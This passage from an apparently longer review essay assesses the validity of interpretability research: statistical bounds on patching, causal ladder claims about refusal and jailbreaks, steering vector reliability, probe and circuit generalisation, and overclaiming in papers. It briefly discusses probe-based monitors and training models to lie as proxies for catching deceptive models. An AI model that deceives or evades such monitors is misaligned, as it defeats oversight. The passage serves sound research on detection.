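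An audit of ten papers on circuits, autoencoders, causal abstraction, patching and probes found that none had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six partly discussed them. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so in part. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section. Of these papers, 19 or 26 relied on a validation measure in place of assumptions, depending on how disagreements between the coders were settled.

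Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the practice is. The second audit used two coders, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. A section on assumptions would normally appear in the body of a paper, so finding none in 30 abstracts is very weak evidence that the papers had none. The coders also agreed on only 57 per cent of papers when judging how fully the papers disclosed their assumptions, and their kappa of 0.26 implies that they would have agreed on about 42 per cent by chance.

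Lin and Liu rightly say that their case doesn't depend on these counts. The dispute over GPT-2 is a better argument for it, because readers could have asked about dormant routes sooner if the original study had listed their absence as an assumption. But stating an assumption doesn't make it true, and Lin and Liu accept that sections stating assumptions could become boilerplate. They therefore also ask researchers to test at least one assumption, or to say what would count against it.

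### Statistical guarantees

Researchers who patch activations usually report an average score from a limited number of runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to say how precise that average is. Researchers first specify which inputs and which interventions the claim covers. If they then draw *n* cases at random and the score lies between 0 and 1, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is at most

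√(ln 40 / 2*n*)

With 1,000 runs, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points either way. The formula only works if researchers choose the number of runs in advance. If they keep checking the results and stop when the score looks good, they will overstate it too often. Asiaee's simplest correction lets them check after every run, but widens the margin at 1,000 runs to about 9.5 points. A more refined version needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in his experiments.

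Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They then give those cases less weight in the average, so that it still describes the interventions they originally specified. The choice of interventions is part of the claim, because a simplified model that matches the original when researchers swap 10 per cent of its variables may not match it when they swap half.

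These guarantees deal with chance, and so with statistical conclusion validity, but they don't help identify the cause. In the small network with three hidden numbers, the misleading patch produces the intended output every time, so its certified score would approach 100 per cent with more runs. A researcher could be certain that the patch works and still be wrong about which number carries the input.

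## How far do interpretability findings generalise, and what may be said of them?

A certified score for a patch covers only the kinds of input and intervention that the researchers sampled. Joshi and colleagues ask when such findings hold more widely, and argue that researchers should state their claims in the language of causal inference. A claim should specify its estimand, its interventions, and its equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

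Two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, belong to the same equivalence class for someone who can only look at them or weigh them, but a magnet separates them. Likewise, researchers can't tell whether a pattern in a model's activations reflects sentiment or topic if the two always change together in the texts they give it. They need texts in which one changes and the other doesn't.

### Three levels of evidence

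Joshi and colleagues sort claims by Pearl's "causal ladder", which has three levels. The table follows their example of a model that refuses harmful requests. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.)

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Researchers can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
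| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the change works against new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal on this prompt | Whether it would work on other prompts |

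Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. Suppose an early layer detects violent words, and this detection affects a later component and also, by a separate route, causes the model to refuse. A probe on the later component could predict refusal very well, even though changing that component would not affect whether the model refuses.

The third level may be easier to reach than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but researchers can test a claim about a specific edit to the activations by rerunning the prompt with that edit, as they did with GPT-2. Claims that describe the change by a concept are harder to test. To find out whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, for instance, researchers have to decide which edit amounts to recognising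 harm and what should stay the same.

The last column is a problem for a paper about generalising, because even evidence from the top level supports a conclusion about only one prompt. Moving up the ladder therefore doesn't make a finding more general. For that, researchers need transport assumptions, which describe how the new setting differs from the old one. Joshi and colleagues appeal to transport theory, and they blame unexamined transport assumptions when edits to a model's stored facts fail on new prompts. But they leave open whether the theory can predict which prompts an edit will work on before the edit is made.

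### Needed for truth or for support?

Their thesis is false for predictions if it means that a finding must be causally sound to hold elsewhere. A probe that detects refusal through some correlated property will keep working wherever the correlation persists, just as extra help predicted reading difficulties in any district that allocated help as A did.

The thesis could also mean that without causal knowledge nobody can tell when a finding will hold, which is closer to what Joshi and colleagues argue. They imagine a sceptic who asks why identification matters if a method works. They answer that nothing guarantees it will keep working, and that anyone deploying a system where safety matters has to ask why it works and when it will stop.

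People can have good evidence without a guarantee, however, and the evidence can be purely correlational. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a statistic that predicts how well steering works. They built each steering vector by subtracting a model's average activations for undesired answers from its average activations for desired ones. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

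SNR = ‖**μ**‖² / (total variance for desired answers + total variance for undesired answers)

Here **μ** is the steering vector and ‖**μ**‖ its length. If the two averages are 3 units apart and each group has a total variance of 9, the ratio is 9/18, or 0.5.

Across six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with the strength of steering, accounting for about 58 per cent of its variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between layers. In artificial data where they knew the true direction, the ratio was also closely related to how well the steering vector matched that direction, which may explain why the ratio predicts steering strength. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that better separation causes better steering, and that something else might cause both.

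A researcher could still use the ratio to decide which behaviours are worth trying to steer. This counts modestly against the strong version of the thesis. The ratio was calculated on one half of each dataset and steering was tested on the other half, so the result applies to similar multiple-choice questions, not to reworded questions or questions collected elsewhere.

### Probes on changed data

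*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on the latents of sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes trained directly on activations. For eight tasks, it tested each probe on 300 examples that differed systematically from the probe's training data. Three tasks changed the language, three altered the names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. The probes trained on latents often did worse than the ordinary ones.

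One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English, meaning it ranked a text with the phrase above a text without it 99 per cent of the time. In French, its AUC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Kantamneni and colleagues then had the phrase translated into 15 languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

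They had suspected that the probes relied on irrelevant latents that happened to correlate with the right answer. So, for three tasks, they asked an AI model to rank the latents by relevance and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. In two of the tasks, this raised the AUC on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost. The larger problem was that relevant latents did not generalise to the changed data.

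The latent's label was wrong because it implied a response to living rooms in any language. The apparent failure of external validity is therefore also a failure of measurement. Researchers could have discovered it by translating two words, without intervening on the model's internals.

### Steering vectors that work on average

Steering a model is an intervention, so its effects are causal, but they vary a great deal between inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. The vectors from all seven types had the desired effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs.

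As with the reading programme, the average effect depends on the mix of inputs and can change sign. Suppose a vector meant to increase honesty raises the score for honest answers by 3 on direct questions and lowers it by 2 on role-play. If 70 per cent of the test inputs are direct questions and the rest are role-play, the average effect is +1.5 (0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2). If only 30 per cent of users' inputs are direct questions, the average effect is −0.5.

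*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis covering 36 datasets and one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat, reports that different types of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly well. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type also tended to be easy to steer with another. The difference in direction is a reason not to call any one vector "the honesty direction". It also means that researchers can control a behaviour to some extent without identifying a unique direction for it. Joshi and colleagues allow for this, since they think steering may only require finding a group of related dimensions, while editing a stored fact requires finding the individual ones.

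Applying a steering vector to prompts that differ from those used to build it is a harder test. Braun cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who found that steering vectors often generalise poorly to such prompts.

### Circuits on new versions of a task

Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains when they replace everything outside the circuit with activations from another prompt:

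faithfulness = (score with circuit − score with everything replaced) / (score of full model − score with everything replaced)

The score is the logit difference, as in the patching experiment. If it is 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 with everything replaced and 3.1 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits carry over between versions of the same task. For example, one version of the task with Mary and John had three people instead of two. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each version, then tested it on 200 new prompts from another version. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other version's own circuit by more than chance could explain. The table gives the results for 136 pairs of versions in three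 models.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Saying which object is in a box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Rai and colleagues stress that only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. But 172 of 272 transfers, or 63 per cent, succeeded when each direction is counted separately. The box task supplied 101 of the pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. Some of the failures may also be small.

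Other drops in faithfulness were large. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first box in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer between positions weakened steadily with distance. Someone who knew this pattern could guess, without knowing what the circuit computes, that a circuit for the third box would do better on questions about the fourth than on questions about the eighth.

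*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme case. It examined the circuits that GPT-2 Small uses to make verbs agree with their subjects in individual sentences, which followed different templates. The circuits overlapped substantially within each of two groups but hardly at all between them.

These circuits rest on evidence from interventions, so such evidence isn't enough to ensure that a finding generalises. It is also unsafe to infer a single mechanism from wide success. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for one circuit in an equal mixture of addition and box questions. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Yet a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28 per cent were in both separate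 circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the box circuit. The mixed circuit worked on both tasks largely because it contained parts of two different circuits.

### Other models and later checkpoints

Transferring a finding to another model is a different problem from transferring it to another prompt. A steering vector from GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, so researchers cannot add it directly to a model with 2,304 activations per layer. They usually try to transfer the method instead.

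In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, whereas the original studies had used only a handful of models. Steering did not improve performance in many of these models, and it made some worse. By contrast, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that a signal-to-noise ratio predicted how well steering worked in all six of their models, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.82. A rule for predicting when a method works may therefore generalise better than the method itself.

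A checkpoint of the same model saved after further training is an intermediate case. An old vector or probe can still be applied to it, but the training may have changed what its direction represents. Da Silva and colleagues compared different models, and Rai and colleagues compared different prompts, so neither result shows how quickly this happens. It can happen, because Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps matched their largest model to an algorithm almost perfectly only after full training. A company that monitors a model with a probe would therefore be wise to retest the probe after each update.

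### Is success on a proxy task enough?

According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) take a more pragmatic approach. They want researchers to choose proxy tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and to judge methods by results on those tasks instead of by internal measures such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. For example, researchers who want to catch a model that lies spontaneously might practise on models they have trained to lie. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish this approach from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely.

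Joshi and colleagues object that the pragmatic approach assumes what it tries to avoid. Success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that predict success on the proxy but failure on the real goal, which they regard as a requirement of identification. As evidence, they note that autoencoder probes fail on changed data, a result they say identifiability makes "predictable rather than surprising".

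They are right that researchers need to rule out such explanations, but researchers can sometimes do so without looking inside the model. If a monitor caught all 300 proxy cases, and those cases were a random sample of the real ones, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of real cases, whatever it is detecting.

The failed probes are also a weak example. Kantamneni and colleagues, who include Nanda, found the failure by testing probes on changed data, as a pragmatist would. Joshi and colleagues explained it afterwards and concede that testing such predictions in advance "remains future work". Ordinary probes trained on the same examples did better, although nobody had identified what those probes detect either. The lack of identification may explain why a probe can fail, but not why one kind failed more than the other.

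The objection has more force when researchers can't randomly sample the real cases, such as lies by models that don't exist yet. They have to assume that a model trained to lie resembles one that lies of its own accord in whatever respects affect the monitor. This is an assumption about causes, and success on the proxy can't confirm it. Barez and colleagues list the "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

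### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Researchers can describe a finding accurately without knowing how far it generalises. Their claims lack interpretive validity if they report that a component "mediates refusal" after testing only one set of prompts, or that a model "encodes" a concept when they have only decoded it with a probe.

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how common this is in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. For each claim, they compared the level of the ladder that the method could reach with the level that the wording suggested. They could read 53.5 per cent of the claims as stronger than their evidence (95 per cent confidence interval about 44 to 63). The difference was usually one level, typically because researchers had done a patching experiment and then wrote about "the circuit". The share was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers,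 so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

The figure is uncertain. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main classifications, and people checked only 43 of the claims against the original papers. When seven AI models independently classified all 186 claims, the share rated as overstated ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 42 per cent as overstated when it worked from a single fixed prompt. The models' agreement score for the level suggested by the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Joshi and colleagues had set a minimum of 0.6 in advance.

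The rules for classifying claims were also strict, giving the claim that a model "may encode" a concept the same level as the claim that it does. The phrase "the circuit" may be harmless if it just means the circuit that the researchers found. Reclassifying the claims that depended only on such conventions of wording lowers the share to 47 per cent.

Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" inconsistently. In the rules for the study, the word suggests a counterfactual claim, the highest level, but in their checklist for other researchers, "X encodes Y" needs only evidence of association. A researcher who trains a probe and writes "encodes" has therefore overstated the result by two levels under the study's rules, even though the checklist permits the wording.

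The study provides some evidence that readers could often take interpretability papers to claim more than they show. It doesn't establish that the researchers meant the stronger claim or that their findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against that conclusion. By their rules, one paper that claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm had overstated its evidence, but several other groups had replicated its findings.

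The checklist is useful whatever the true percentage is. Researchers use it to name the alternatives they haven't ruled out and the limits of their claim, such as one model and one grammatical task in English. A claim restricted this way may be less exciting, but a later failure on French or on a larger model wouldn't refute it.

### Do higher tiers of evaluation need the lower ones?

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose grading interpretation methods in five tiers, each requiring stronger independent evidence than the one below. The table shows the tiers and how Sanchez and Yu rate two methods. One, iterative random forests, finds combinations of variables, such as genes, that predict a biological outcome. The other, generative causal testing, uses a language model's representations of text to predict brain activity, and turns the predictions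 into hypotheses about what each brain region responds to.

| Tier | What a method needs | Iterative random forests | Generative causal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An accurate model, and faithful explanations that are relevant to the task | Robust | Partial |
| 2 | Review by independent experts that is feasible at scale | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | Stable results that different users understand in the same way | Robust | Partial |
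| 4 | Success on many other datasets and tasks | Partial | Partial |
| 5 | New predictions that experiments then confirm | Robust | Robust |

Generative causal testing gets the top rating on tier 5 with only partial ratings below it, so a method doesn't have to master the lower tiers first. (It could still need to meet them in part, since neither method fails a tier completely.)

In this method, a language model summarises the phrases that a predictive model links to the strongest activity in a brain region, perhaps as "body parts". It then writes a story on that theme, and researchers measure how people's brains respond. Sanchez and Yu point out that the summary may oversimplify the predictive model or invent something, which would make it a poor explanation of that model. But if the region responds to the story as predicted, the hypothesis about the brain has gained support, even if the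 summary describes the predictive model poorly.

Tier 5 therefore neither requires an explanation to be faithful nor shows that it is. The experiment supports a claim about the brain, but it doesn't show whether anyone has understood the model. Success in one experiment also doesn't show that the method would work on other datasets, which is the subject of tier 4.

The ratings need some caution, partly because Sanchez and Yu assigned them and Yu helped to develop all four methods rated. For iterative random forests, they count a comparison of 20 interactions in fruit flies with published research under both tier 2 and tier 5, although matching published experiments doesn't test a new prediction. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments did confirm 4 of 5 new predictions, but with only five tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

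When researchers interpret a language model to understand that model, their hypothesis is about the model itself, so testing new predictions gives evidence about whether their explanation is faithful. For example, someone who believes that a latent detects mentions of living rooms can predict, before running the model, that it will also respond to mentions in French. That prediction would have been wrong for the latent that Kantamneni and colleagues studied.
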